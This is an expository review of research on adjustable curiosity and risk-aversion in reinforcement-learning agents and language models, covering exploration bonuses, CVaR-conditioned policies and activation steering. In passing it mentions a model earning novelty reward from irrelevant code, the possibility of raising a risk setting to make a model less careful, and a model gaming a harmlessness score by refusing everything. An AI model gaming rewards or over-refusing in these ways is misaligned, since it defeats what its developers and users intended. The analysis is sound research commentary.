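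They tested both bonuses on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with four sets of maths problems. The perplexity bonus raised GRPO's average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on each of the two sets from AIME, a US school competition. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so this is less than one extra problem per attempt. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose more on the 2024 set, from 41.9% to 48.5%. The critic's bonus raised average accuracy under PPO, an older training method, from 46.5% to 48.6% when the critic had 16 outputs, but brought almost no gain when it had two.

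The schedule for ω mattered as much as the bonus itself. When Dai and colleagues kept ω constant throughout training, the average was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. Reducing ω steadily gave 48.7%, and keeping the bonus strong early and then removing it abruptly gave 50.6%.

Dai and colleagues also describe a "calibration collapse". Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model's right answers had lower perplexity than its wrong ones, so its confidence was some guide to which answers to trust. The gap shrank during training and eventually vanished, but it remained when they used the perplexity bonus. Jin and colleagues found a similar narrowing in a different model, and it was worse when they deliberately lowered entropy.

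In the terms used earlier, the model lost sensitivity, so "calibration" is a slightly misleading name for the loss. Adjusting an answer threshold would not restore sensitivity. The reward was meant to encourage exploration, but it also affected how useful the model's confidence was.

### MERCI

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, returned to counting in October 2025 with a method called MERCI, which relies on a statistical trick with coin flips. Each time the model reaches a point in its reasoning, the algorithm tosses 20 imaginary coins and records each result as +1 or −1. A second network learns to predict the results from the text so far. It can't predict a fair coin, so its best guess for each coin is the average of the tosses recorded at that point. After one visit the average is +1 or −1 and its square is 1. After n visits the square is 1/n on average. For a network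 f that predicts d coins,

(1/d) × ‖f(s)‖² ≈ 1/n(s)

where n(s) is the number of visits to point s. The network gives similar outputs for similar text, so the count extends to reasoning that resembles earlier reasoning without repeating it word for word.

The algorithm keeps only part of this signal. In the maths experiments it selects the 30% of tokens with the highest values, discards isolated ones, and drops material unrelated to the problem, such as stray computer code. It then combines the rest into one bonus for the answer:

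bonus = √[(1/l) × Σ (1/d) × ‖f(s)‖²]

where l is the answer's length and the sum runs over the tokens it kept. Only answers with a larger bonus than the average for their group benefit. A cap prevents novelty from adding more than half to a right answer's advantage or removing more than half of a wrong answer's penalty.

The gains in average accuracy on maths were of similar size to those from Curiosity-Driven Exploration. (DAPO is a refinement of GRPO. The two studies used different mixtures of tests, so only the figures within a row are comparable.)

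| Bonus | Model and training method | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Critic disagreement | Qwen3-4B-Base, PPO | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| MERCI | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 40.5% | 42.2% |
| MERCI | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 42.2% | 44.9% |

Used with GRPO, MERCI also increased the average share of maths problems that the model solved at least once in repeated attempts, from 65.8% to 67.4%. When Zhang and colleagues instead continued ordinary GRPO from step 120 to step 260, this share fell to 61.6%, although average accuracy rose slightly to 41.0%.

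They then trained another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write database queries and tested it on both the collection of databases used in training and a new one. With GRPO, the bonus added 2.3 points on the familiar collection and 3.3 on the new one. With DAPO, it added 0.9 points on the familiar collection and 0.5 on the new one. Before this training, the model had solved 94.6% of problems in the new collection at least once in 16 attempts. GRPO cut this to 82.9%, and adding the MERCI bonus raised it only to 85.6%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss.

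The filters were essential. Without the filter that removes irrelevant material, average maths accuracy fell to 38.9%, below the 40.5% of GRPO with no bonus. Irrelevant code is also novel, and a model rewarded for it wastes effort, much as a game-playing agent does when watching television static.

### Exploration as a task of its own

In maths problems, a model can explore only its own reasoning. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, May 2026) studied exploration in three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The agent types a command, such as one to open a drawer, and reads what happens.

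Ye and colleagues used the software behind each world to list checkpoints, which are the places, objects and possible actions that a thorough explorer should discover. Their measure, exploration checkpoint coverage, is the share of checkpoints the agent reaches:

coverage = checkpoints discovered ÷ total checkpoints

Each agent was told to explore for up to 100 steps, with no task to complete. The small open models covered between 22% and 31% on average, GPT-4.1 covered 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5 covered 90%. Ordinary training on tasks reduced the small models' coverage, from 28.5% to 18.8% in Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. In one bedroom, a task-trained model looked around once and reported that it was finished.

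Poor exploration can be worse than no exploration. Ye and colleagues had models explore a world and summarize what they found, then gave each summary to a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, which attempted tasks in the same world. Claude Opus 4.5's summaries raised the copy's success rate by 8.6 points on average, and GPT-4.1's raised it by 2.0. Summaries from each of the small open models lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Even an agent trained to explore produced harmful summaries when it had only ten steps. Ye and colleagues attribute the harm to incomplete or noisy information, which takes up the model's attention without providing what it needs.

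They then used coverage as a reward, alternating between practice at tasks and practice at exploring. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average success rates across the three worlds, with and without an exploration phase before each task.

| Training | Acting directly | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

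Training on exploration alone doubled the success rate at tasks the model had never practised. Similarly, the Never Give Up agent became good at Breakout when it trained only on novelty. Training on both exploration and tasks helped even when the agent had no chance to explore first, apparently because it had learned to respond to failure. In failed attempts, the agent trained only on tasks repeated actions 63% of the time and never recovered from an error. The agent trained on both repeated actions 25% of the time and recovered from errors 20% of the time.

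### Whether the models are curious

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to the word "curiosity" for much of this work. Their group includes Schmidhuber, the pioneer of curiosity rewards. They argue that current language-model agents explore "stochastically", by drawing varied samples from a fixed set of probabilities. A curious agent, on their account, has to meet four requirements:

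1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the episode because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions according to how much it expects to learn from them.
4. The improvement outlasts the text that the model currently has in view.

They add a fifth requirement for open-ended curiosity, which is that the agent decides for itself what to investigate.

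They criticise Curiosity-Driven Exploration by name under the first requirement. Perplexity describes the model's own output, so rewarding it encourages varied answers without teaching the agent how the world behaves. MERCI's problem with irrelevant code supports this criticism, since the model could earn novelty rewards without discovering anything. But the criticism applies less well to Dai and colleagues' second bonus, which is large where the critic's predictions of an answer's reward disagree with each other. That reward comes from outside the model. The critic still fails the second requirement, because it learns between training episodes and not within them.

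Zhang and colleagues also have a partial defence. In a maths problem, the next situation is the text so far plus one more token, so the model has no hidden world to predict and the only uncertainty is about the reward. A model working alone on maths therefore has very little to be curious about under the definition Amayuelas and colleagues propose.

Amayuelas and colleagues reply to three other views. One is that a language model already learns within an episode, because its predictions improve as observations accumulate in its text. They grant that this may satisfy the first two requirements, but answer that the model doesn't choose actions in order to learn, and that it loses the improvement once the text is gone. Another view is that agents with tools already investigate their environment. They reply that interacting with something is necessary for curiosity but not enough. The third is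 that reinforcement learning already changes a model's weights. They agree that it does, but reply that the change comes too late to guide what the agent does next.

The first reply is weaker than the others. Ye and colleagues trained agents to act for information, and those agents wrote notes that another agent could use later, which comes close to meeting the third and fourth requirements. Nobody scored the agents' predictions, so it is unknown whether they met the first two. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a network may contain an unidentified predictive component. Given that possibility, they can conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which is easier to defend than their statement that current agents do not explore curiously.

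Raising the sampling temperature is the easiest way for a developer to make a model's behaviour more varied. If a model gives three options probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 changes them to about 70%, 22% and 7%. Unlikely options become more likely whether or not they would teach the agent anything. Temperature treats an option that has failed ten times the same as an untried one, unless those failures have already changed the model's probabilities. The extra variety also continues on the last try, when new information is no longer useful. Because temperature acts on each token separately, it seldom produces a sustained new approach. A plan that needs five independent choices, each with a 10% chance, will appear about once in 100,000 attempts. Higher temperature can also make answers much less accurate, as Cacioli's experiments showed.

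### Measuring exploration separately from its use

An agent's total score may not show whether it explores badly or makes bad use of what it finds. Suppose two language models play a slot machine with two levers for 100 rounds. One lever pays out 80% of the time and the other 50%. The first model pulls the worse lever for 50 rounds, then switches to the better one and stays with it. The second model alternates between them throughout. Both can expect 65 payouts, but the first explored too late and the second ignored what it had learned.

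A researcher can isolate exploration by stopping each model after 50 rounds and giving its record to a simple rule that always picks the lever with the better results so far. The rule picks the worse lever when given the first model's record and almost always picks the better one when given the second's. The researcher can isolate exploitation by giving both models the same complete record and allowing each one more pull, so that exploring has no benefit.

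Ye and colleagues applied the first method to their text worlds by giving notes from different explorers to the same agent. Any difference in the agent's success must come from the notes. This measures a model's skill at exploring when told to, and Claude Opus 4.5's high coverage may simply reflect its greater general ability.

To measure a drive to explore, Amayuelas and colleagues suggest offering the agent actions that are about equally good for its task and checking whether it prefers the more informative one. If the preference disappears when the researcher turns off the curiosity signal, the signal was responsible. The single-try game from the first section is a stricter test because the agent can't later use what it learns.

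### A trait or a skill

None of the studies of curiosity rewards above ran such a test on its trained models. Dai et al. and Zhang et al. designed their bonuses to raise maths or database scores, and judged them mainly by those scores. The perplexity bonus worked best on a schedule that removed it before training ended. It helped produce a more able model, but there is little reason to think a larger ω would produce a more curious one.

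Ye and colleagues came closest to varying curiosity by degrees when they changed the balance between task practice and exploration practice. These are the results for Qwen3-4B in the household world:

| Task practice : exploration practice | Acting directly | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 49.7% | 54.4% |
| 1 : 10 | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| 1 : 5 | 79.5% | 73.2% |
| 1 : 3 | 82.7% | 83.9% |
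| 3 : 1 | 86.1% | 88.1% |
| 5 : 1 | 90.5% | 92.7% |
| 10 : 1 | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| Tasks only | 84.6% | 84.3% |

The published comparison gives success rates but not coverage, so we can't tell whether agents explored steadily more as exploration took up a larger share of their practice. Their success at tasks varied by about 40 points, partly because agents that practised exploring more practised tasks less. Varying the ratio of exploration to task practice is a good way to find the most capable agent, but using it to adjust an agent's curiosity also changes the agent's competence.

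The evidence on transfer is also more about success than curiosity. Ye and colleagues altered the household world by moving objects, changing what an agent had to do before using them, and adding distracting items. The agent with combined training, when it explored first, succeeded most often and its performance dropped the least. This is useful for an agent that has to work in unfamiliar places, but it doesn't show that the agent would explore more than others if it had a choice. Users also can't adjust how much these models explore after training, because none of them takes a level of curiosity as an input the way Agent57's network does.

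## Policies trained to accept a risk setting

In 2021 roboticists built agents that take a risk level as an input, much as Agent57 takes a level of curiosity. A group at Tulane University did the same for language models in September 2026. In both cases, the risk level is the fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, that the agent tries to improve.

### Learning the whole spread of returns

An agent's return is the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate only the average return of each action. Théate and Ernst (2022) explain in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole probability distribution of the return. The agent can then tell a dependable action from one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in disaster. Many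 versions learn quantiles of this distribution. An action's 10% quantile, for example, is the value that its return falls at or below 10% of the time.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes in such a distribution. The risk level α is the fraction of outcomes included in that average. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and a lower α makes the agent more risk-averse. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a crowd or a long route around it, and each route has ten equally likely returns.

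| Route | Returns, worst to best | Average | CVaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −10, 2, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 12 | 7.0 | −4.0 | 6.0 |
| Long | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |

At α = 0.2 only the two worst returns count, so the short route scores (−10 + 2)/2 = −4 and the robot takes the long route. At α = 0.8 the eight worst count, and the robot takes the short route. The two routes score the same at α = 0.7.

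Unlike a curved utility function, CVaR leaves the payoffs unchanged and adjusts how much weight each one gets, which fits the view of risk that Clatterbuck and her co-authors prefer. But it can be extreme. At α = 0.2, the robot would take the long route even if the short route's best return were 1,000. Théate and Ernst make it less extreme by scoring each action on a weighted mix of its average return and its CVaR. If the tail is the worst 20%, the robot takes the short route only when the average gets more than about 89% of the weight.

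An agent that has learned these distributions can adjust its caution by recalculating CVaR for each action. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) describes a driving agent that does this and is trained only once for all risk levels. But the calculation has to cover every possible action, so it doesn't suit a robot whose speed and steering can take any value in a range.

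### A robot with an adjustable risk level

In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) solved this problem with two networks. One estimates the distribution of returns and the other chooses the action, and both receive α as an input. The robot earned reward for moving towards a series of waypoints and 10 points for reaching the last one. It lost 10 points for a collision and a small amount for each step.

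The algorithm drew α at random between 0 and 1 at the start of each training episode and kept it until the end. In the more successful version, it drew a new α whenever it learned from a stored experience, so the networks could learn about several levels of caution from one near miss. After 5,000 simulated episodes, Choi and colleagues tested the robot in 50 new layouts. They used two types of sensor: one with a narrow view ahead, and one that covered all directions but kept only a tenth of the readings.

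| Risk level α | Collisions per episode, narrow view | Reward, narrow view | Collisions per episode, sparse readings | Reward, sparse readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 403.9 | 0.19 | 487.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 451.3 | 0.29 | 512.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 452.0 | 0.42 | 507.6 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 458.8 | 0.55 | 505.2 |

With sparse readings, lowering α from 1 to 0.25 cut collisions by 65% and reward by only 3%. With the narrow view, it cut collisions by 42% and reward by 12%. Collisions with the narrow view were lowest at α = 0.5, but the number of collisions varied greatly between episodes, so the small increase from 0.5 to 0.25 may be noise.

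With sparse readings, the agent also earned more at α = 0.5 than at α = 1, the neutral setting, where it aims for the highest average reward. A perfectly trained agent should earn the most on average at α = 1, so this one had evidently not reached its best there. One network covering many risk levels also did at least as well as separate networks. At the settings Choi and colleagues compared, it averaged 0.64 collisions with the narrow view, against 0.91 for agents they had trained for a single level each.

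They then ran the narrow-view agent on a real robot along a 54-metre office course, once in each direction at each setting. The two runs took a total of 221 seconds at both α = 0.25 and α = 0.75, with no collisions at the lower setting and one at the higher. An agent trained only for α = 0.25 also avoided collisions but took 269 seconds. Two runs per setting is very little evidence, but it suggests that the adjustable robot became more careful without slowing down. The skill carried over from simulation to a real office, though both involved the same kind of task.

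### Setting the level from the agent's uncertainty

In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues argued that no fixed risk level is best. They computed a policy for crossing a grid containing lava in light wind, then changed the wind and compared risk levels (α) in steps of 0.1. The best level was 0.5 in a stronger wind from the same direction, 0.1 in a north wind and 0.9 in an east wind. In the east wind, 34% of attempts ended in lava at the best level and 49% at the worst. But with only 100 attempts at each level, chance alone could easily produce a range that wide.

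Their experiments with simulated walking robots are more convincing. They let the agent set its own risk level at every step:

α = exp(−u)

Here u is the error from random network distillation, which is small in familiar situations, so α is near 1 there. α falls to 0.37 when u is 1 and to 0.14 when u is 2. Burda and colleagues used this error to draw their agent towards unfamiliar situations, but here it makes the agent more careful in them.

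On rough ground with obstacles, the adaptive walker eventually fell about a quarter as often as a risk-neutral one, and its failure rate was as low as one-seventh that of walkers with fixed risk levels. Walkers at two of the fixed levels earned more reward, because reward depended mainly on distance. In some runs of another task, the adaptive agent stayed so cautious that it explored too little to learn to walk well.

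Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated that criticism in *DRL-ORA* and added that the method depends heavily on the design of the novelty network. They instead estimate uncertainty from disagreement among several networks. They also found that an agent learned to balance a pole on a cart better if α was raised from 0.1 to 0.9 during training and then lowered again, rather than kept fixed. Adapting the risk level automatically may make agents safer, but the user can then no longer choose it.

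### When caution prevents learning

A cautious agent may earn less because it gives up some reward for safety, or because it never learned to do better. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a maze in which both can happen. A short path to the target passes a zone where a guard is present 20% of the time and, when present, takes an average of 32 points. The average loss to the guard is therefore 6.4 points, which is less than the agent would lose by taking the detour. A risk-neutral agent should take the short path, and a sufficiently risk-averse one should take the long path.

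The standard method of training for CVaR found neither path. It learns only from the worst attempts in each batch, here the worst 5%. At one stage of training, about 90% of attempts reached neither the target nor the guard, and all earned the same low return. The worst 5% therefore all had the same return, which gave the algorithm no basis for reinforcing one behaviour over another. It discarded any successful attempts. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

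Their solution starts training at α = 1 and gradually lowers α, while sampling more episodes with difficult conditions. The resulting agent learned the long path. Its average return is lower than a risk-neutral agent's, which is the intended trade-off, whereas the standard agent had failed to learn the skill. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) instead combines the usual CVaR update with one aimed at the cutoff between the worst outcomes and the rest.

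### Risk-conditioned fine-tuning of language models

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the replies. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average score, so many good replies can make up for an occasional toxic one. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained for CVaR instead, and adopted the gradual start that Greenberg and colleagues had proposed. Their models wrote more positive film reviews and less toxic comments than models trained by ordinary RLHF, especially after the most negative prompts. But each model had a fixed risk level, so changing the risk level meant training another model.

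Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model for a range of levels. The model receives a prompt x and a level α and writes a reply y. Its net score is

G = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x, α) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model gives to the reply, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The second term penalises the model for drifting from the original, with a strength of β = 0.05. Training draws α at random from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tries to maximise the CVaR of G at that level, averaged over prompts.

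To find the worst replies, earlier methods ranked a batch and kept the bottom of it. Liu and colleagues use an equivalent definition of CVaR that involves a threshold η:

CVaR = the maximum over η of [η − (1/α) × average of max(η − G, 0)]

For the short route in the earlier example, with α = 0.2 and η = 2, only the return of −10 falls below the threshold, by 12 points. The average shortfall over the ten outcomes is 1.2, and dividing it by 0.2 gives 6. The result is 2 − 6 = −4, the same as before. A threshold of 0 gives −5 and a threshold of 9 gives −4.5, so neither is the maximum.

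A small network learns to predict the best threshold for each prompt and risk level. Training lowers the threshold when more than a fraction α of replies score below it and raises it when fewer do. All replies above the threshold get the same credit, so the model gets no extra credit for turning a good reply into an excellent one. A reply below the threshold loses 1/α points of credit for each point it falls short, which is 10 points at α = 0.1 but only 1.1 at α = 0.9.

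The model's response to α comes from a gating network, which converts α into five mixture weights that add up to 1. Each weight multiplies its own set of adjustments to the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text:

weights at level α = original weights + m₁(α)Δ₁ + … + m₅(α)Δ₅

The original weights stay frozen. For the smallest model tested, the additions increased the number of weights by about 1% and training time by 8%. With only one set of adjustments, the mixture weight is always 1, so the model can't respond to α. That model scored 7.34 on a harmlessness test at α = 0.2, compared with 8.54 for a model with five sets. Using 16 sets improved the average score by only 0.4%, and using 32 made it slightly worse.

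Liu and colleagues also prove a bound for levels between those used in training:

shortfall from the best possible CVaR ≤ ε + 2Lh

Here ε is the largest shortfall at the trained levels, h is the widest gap between neighbouring levels, and L limits how quickly CVaR changes with α. The proof compares an untrained level with the nearest trained one. Between them, the best possible value and the model's own value each change by at most Lh, and the shortfall at the trained level is at most ε.

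The bound explains why closer spacing should help, but it gives no practical guarantee here. Under the paper's formula, L is at least the full range of G divided by the lowest level. With a lowest level of 0.1 and h = 0.2, the term 2Lh is at least four times the full range, so every possible result satisfies the bound.

### Results on three language models

The three tasks were to complete film reviews positively, continue text without toxicity, and respond harmlessly to requests from 19 categories of harm. Risk in these experiments means a low-scoring or harmful reply, and the model never chooses between gambles over money. For each prompt, the model wrote 64 replies, and its score at level α was the average score of the worst fraction α of those replies.

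The table gives scores on the harmful-request task, Safe-RLHF, at two levels not used in training. Higher scores are safer. Scores at 0.8 are higher partly because they include better replies, so the useful comparisons are within each column.

| Method | Pythia-70M, α = 0.2 | Pythia-70M, α = 0.8 | Pythia-2.8B, α = 0.2 | Pythia-2.8B, α = 0.8 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, α = 0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, α = 0.8 |
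|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | −2.78 | −2.33 | −2.70 | −2.26 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 1.03 | 1.68 | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Trained only for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 8.53 | 9.19 | 8.59 | 9.25 |
| Trained only for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 5.62 | 8.79 | 5.68 | 8.86 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 8.57 | 9.35 | 8.63 | 9.42 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 8.61 | 9.38 | 8.68 | 9.44 |

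The risk-conditioned model performed about as well as separate models trained for each risk level, and far better than a model given an instruction stating α and its meaning. On this task, another language model acting as judge chose the separate models' replies slightly more often, 52% to 56% of the time for Pythia-70M.

The figures for the larger models need replication. On Safe-RLHF, every published score for Pythia-2.8B in the first four rows is exactly 0.05 above Pythia-70M's score. The same is true of the other single-level models, and the other two tasks show constant differences of 0.01 and 0.005, for a total of 84 matching differences. Separate training runs would hardly ever produce such a pattern. Surprisingly, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts out barely safer than a raw model about a hundredth of its size, even though its developer had trained it to avoid harmful replies. Until someone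 explains these patterns, the larger models provide little independent support for the results on Pythia-70M.

To test whether the setting works by degrees, Liu and colleagues varied α but always scored the worst 20% of replies. As α increased from 0.12 to 0.46 on Pythia-70M, the Safe-RLHF score rose from 8.42 to 8.55, then fell steadily to 6.12. The setting therefore changes the worst replies gradually, apart from a small reversal at the cautious end. A model trained only at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 scored lower at α = 0.8 than the model trained on all five levels (9.01 compared with 9.19).

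### The price of caution

Liu and colleagues don't report plain averages, but the score at α = 0.8 is close to one. On film reviews, the Pythia-70M model trained only for α = 0.1 scored 0.79 at α = 0.8, against 0.91 for a model trained for 0.8. Caution seems to have lowered the score by about 13%, though results varied widely between runs. On Safe-RLHF, the drop was less than 1%, and the model trained for 0.1 beat the one trained for 0.9. Too little caution lowered scores much more on the worst replies. The film-review model trained for 0.9 scored only 0.29 on its worst 20% of replies, compared with 0.66 for the model trained for 0.1.

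The objective makes it doubtful that the loss on film reviews is the intended trade, though it looks like it. A robot may have to give up some average reward to avoid rare collisions, because it can't control whether someone steps into its path. But a language model generates its own reply, and the reward model always gives the same reply to the same prompt the same score.

Suppose the original model writes two replies with equal probability, their scores are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The policy with the highest average G writes the better reply 73% of the time. The penalty for drifting then cancels the difference in scores, so G is 0.62 for both replies. The worst fraction of outcomes is no worse than the average, so training for caution can't improve on this policy. The same reasoning works for any number of replies and any α, so a model flexible enough to reach the optimum would behave identically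 at every risk level.

The trained models did behave differently, so the differences must come from limits on what they could represent or learn. A low α probably makes a limited model's training focus on improving its worst replies at the expense of its typical ones. That is useful to a developer, but it is more like choosing which skill a model practises than changing the attitude of an equally skilled model.

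None of the three tasks measures knowledge, reasoning or helpfulness with harmless requests, so it is unclear whether broader competence stays constant. A model could score well on harmlessness by refusing everything. Sample replies from Pythia-2.8B suggest that α affects more than whether the model refuses. When asked how to poison a boss, the model refused at all four settings shown, but at α = 0.8 it added that anyone making a poison should have professional supervision.

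The evidence on transfer is limited to new prompts from the same datasets. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted way to choose α for a particular use, and that someone could deliberately raise it to make a model less careful. They recommend that developers restrict users to a tested range of α values in medicine, law and other high-stakes fields.

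## Steering risk choices and personality traits through a model's activations

Unlike risk-conditioned fine-tuning, steering works on a finished model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes its activations to the next. The developer picks a layer and adds the steering vector there:

steered activations = original activations + c × steering vector

A user can raise the multiplier c, lower it or make it negative at any time, which seems ideal for tuning a trait by degrees. Researchers have tried this on confidence, attitudes to risk and dozens of personality traits.

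### From 3,000 choices to a vector

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built a risk vector for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They first mapped which gambles the model preferred. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, so its three probabilities define it, and it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners are the certain payoffs. The model chose between two gambles. The researchers kept the one it chose, replaced the other with a random new gamble and asked again, without telling the model its earlier choices. They repeated this 3,000 times.

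The procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from a distribution that nobody can write down directly. It assumes that the model chooses gamble A over gamble B with probability

P(A over B) = w(A) / [w(A) + w(B)]

where w is the strength of the model's preference for a gamble. Suppose w is 3 for A and 1 for B. When A is the current winner and B challenges it, B wins 25% of the time. When B is the current winner and A challenges it, A wins 75% of the time. The two kinds of switch balance out only if A is the current winner three times as often as B. The time each gamble spends as the winner is therefore proportional to w, and smoothing the winners across the triangle gives a preference map.

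Zhu and colleagues then asked the model to say in one word how much each gamble appealed to it, and recorded its activations. For each layer, they used regression to predict a gamble's value on the preference map from that layer's activations. They scaled the regression coefficients to length 1 and used them as the layer's steering vector.

They made two other vectors for comparison. One came from the same regression, but used certainty equivalents instead of the preference map. To get these, they asked the model for the most it would pay to play each gamble. The other vector was the average difference between the activations for 20 risk words, such as "gamble" and "peril", and 19 safety words, such as "shelter" and "prudence", and didn't use the model's choices.

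A vector built from the preference map may not represent risk attitude alone. Anyone who likes money prefers a better chance of $100, whatever their attitude to risk. The vector points towards gambles the model prefers, which aren't necessarily those with the widest spread of outcomes. The map's shape also matched neither expected utility theory, which uses the curved utility functions described earlier, nor prospect theory, a leading account of how people depart from expected utility.

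### Effects on choices, ratings and text

Zhu and colleagues tested the vectors on four choices that psychologists have long used to study risk.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Average result of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | Win $3,200 |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | Lose $3,200 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | Lose $5 |

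People tend to gamble in the second and third cases and play safe in the other two. For each case, the researchers compared the probability that the model would gamble with the multiplier at +900 and at −900:

steerability = average over the four cases of [P(gamble at +900) − P(gamble at −900)]

If steering raises the probability from 30% to 80% in two cases and has no effect in the others, steerability is 0.25.

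Both vectors based on the model's own behaviour worked as intended, with positive multipliers making gambling more likely and negative ones making it less likely. The vector built from contrasting words barely changed the model's choices. The two behavioural vectors worked best at layer 39, close to the model's output. However, Zhu and colleagues selected the best layer using the same four cases, so the effect might be smaller on new gambles.

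They also asked the model to rate 150 real-world risks from 1 to 7, including bungee jumping, heavy drinking and betting on horses. The preference-map vector worked best at layer 8. It moved ratings more than either of the other vectors, although its lead over the certainty-equivalent vector was small when the multiplier was positive. The word vector also affected ratings, and with negative multipliers it affected them more than the certainty-equivalent vector did. A vector built from contrasting words may capture how people write about danger but not what leads the model to gamble.

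Finally, the researchers steered the model's last layer while it completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam…". Positive steering with the preference-map vector produced more phrases like "slightly risky", and negative steering produced more disapproval. The evidence consists of word counts and sample sentences, and the samples are mixed. For example, the model still called cheating "a very bad idea" under positive steering.

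The results on ratings and text are fairly good evidence of transfer, since vectors derived from a few thousand choices about money changed how the model described drinking and motorcycling. But the vector that worked best for choices was at layer 39, while the one that worked best for ratings was at layer 8, so a developer who had to choose one layer would probably get a weaker effect on at least one task. The preference-map and certainty-equivalent methods are both reasonable ways to measure the same attitude, yet their vectors disagreed in the earlier layers. Their correlation was −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10, close to where ratings were easiest to steer, and 0.64 at layer 41.

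When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the model gambled every time in all four cases. The vectors changed its ratings but had no noticeable effect on its choices.

Zhu and colleagues did not measure competence. They could have done so by offering the steered model a choice between a 60% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $100. No attitude to risk justifies choosing the 50% chance, so a model that chose it more often under steering would be making mistakes. In two of their four cases, the options have different average payoffs, so a change in choices may reflect either a new attitude to risk or a failure to take those averages into account.

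### A map of 53 traits

Most work on steering personality uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model answers questions after being told to display a trait, then after being told to avoid it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two sets of answers.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied this method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI. They steered each model with multipliers from 0 to 2.5, and gpt-oss-20b scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. They then sorted the traits into three classes:

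- A natural trait scores at least 70 without steering, and full-strength steering adds no more than 10 points.
- A steerable trait scores below 70 without steering, and full-strength steering adds at least 10 points.
- An intractable trait scores below 70 and barely responds, or the model refuses to write the examples needed to build a vector.

The table shows how many traits fell into each class and the average gain from full-strength steering. (The general traits for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the model would not write examples of "evil".)

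| Area | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Average gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical conversation | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General style and personality | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Primary-school teaching | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Work as an agent | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

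Zeng and colleagues define "curious", one of the nine agent traits, as exploring and asking questions beyond the most obvious path. All nine traits were already near their ceiling in both models, so steering had little room to increase curiosity. The researchers did not systematically test negative multipliers, so it is unknown whether the same vector could make a model less curious.

A high score for curiosity here means the model wrote curious answers. One test question was how the model would explore whether anything important was missing from a table, which almost guarantees a curious reply. A model can evidently describe careful exploration much better than it explores, since the smaller Qwen3-4B reached less than 30% of the checkpoints in Ye and colleagues' text-based worlds.

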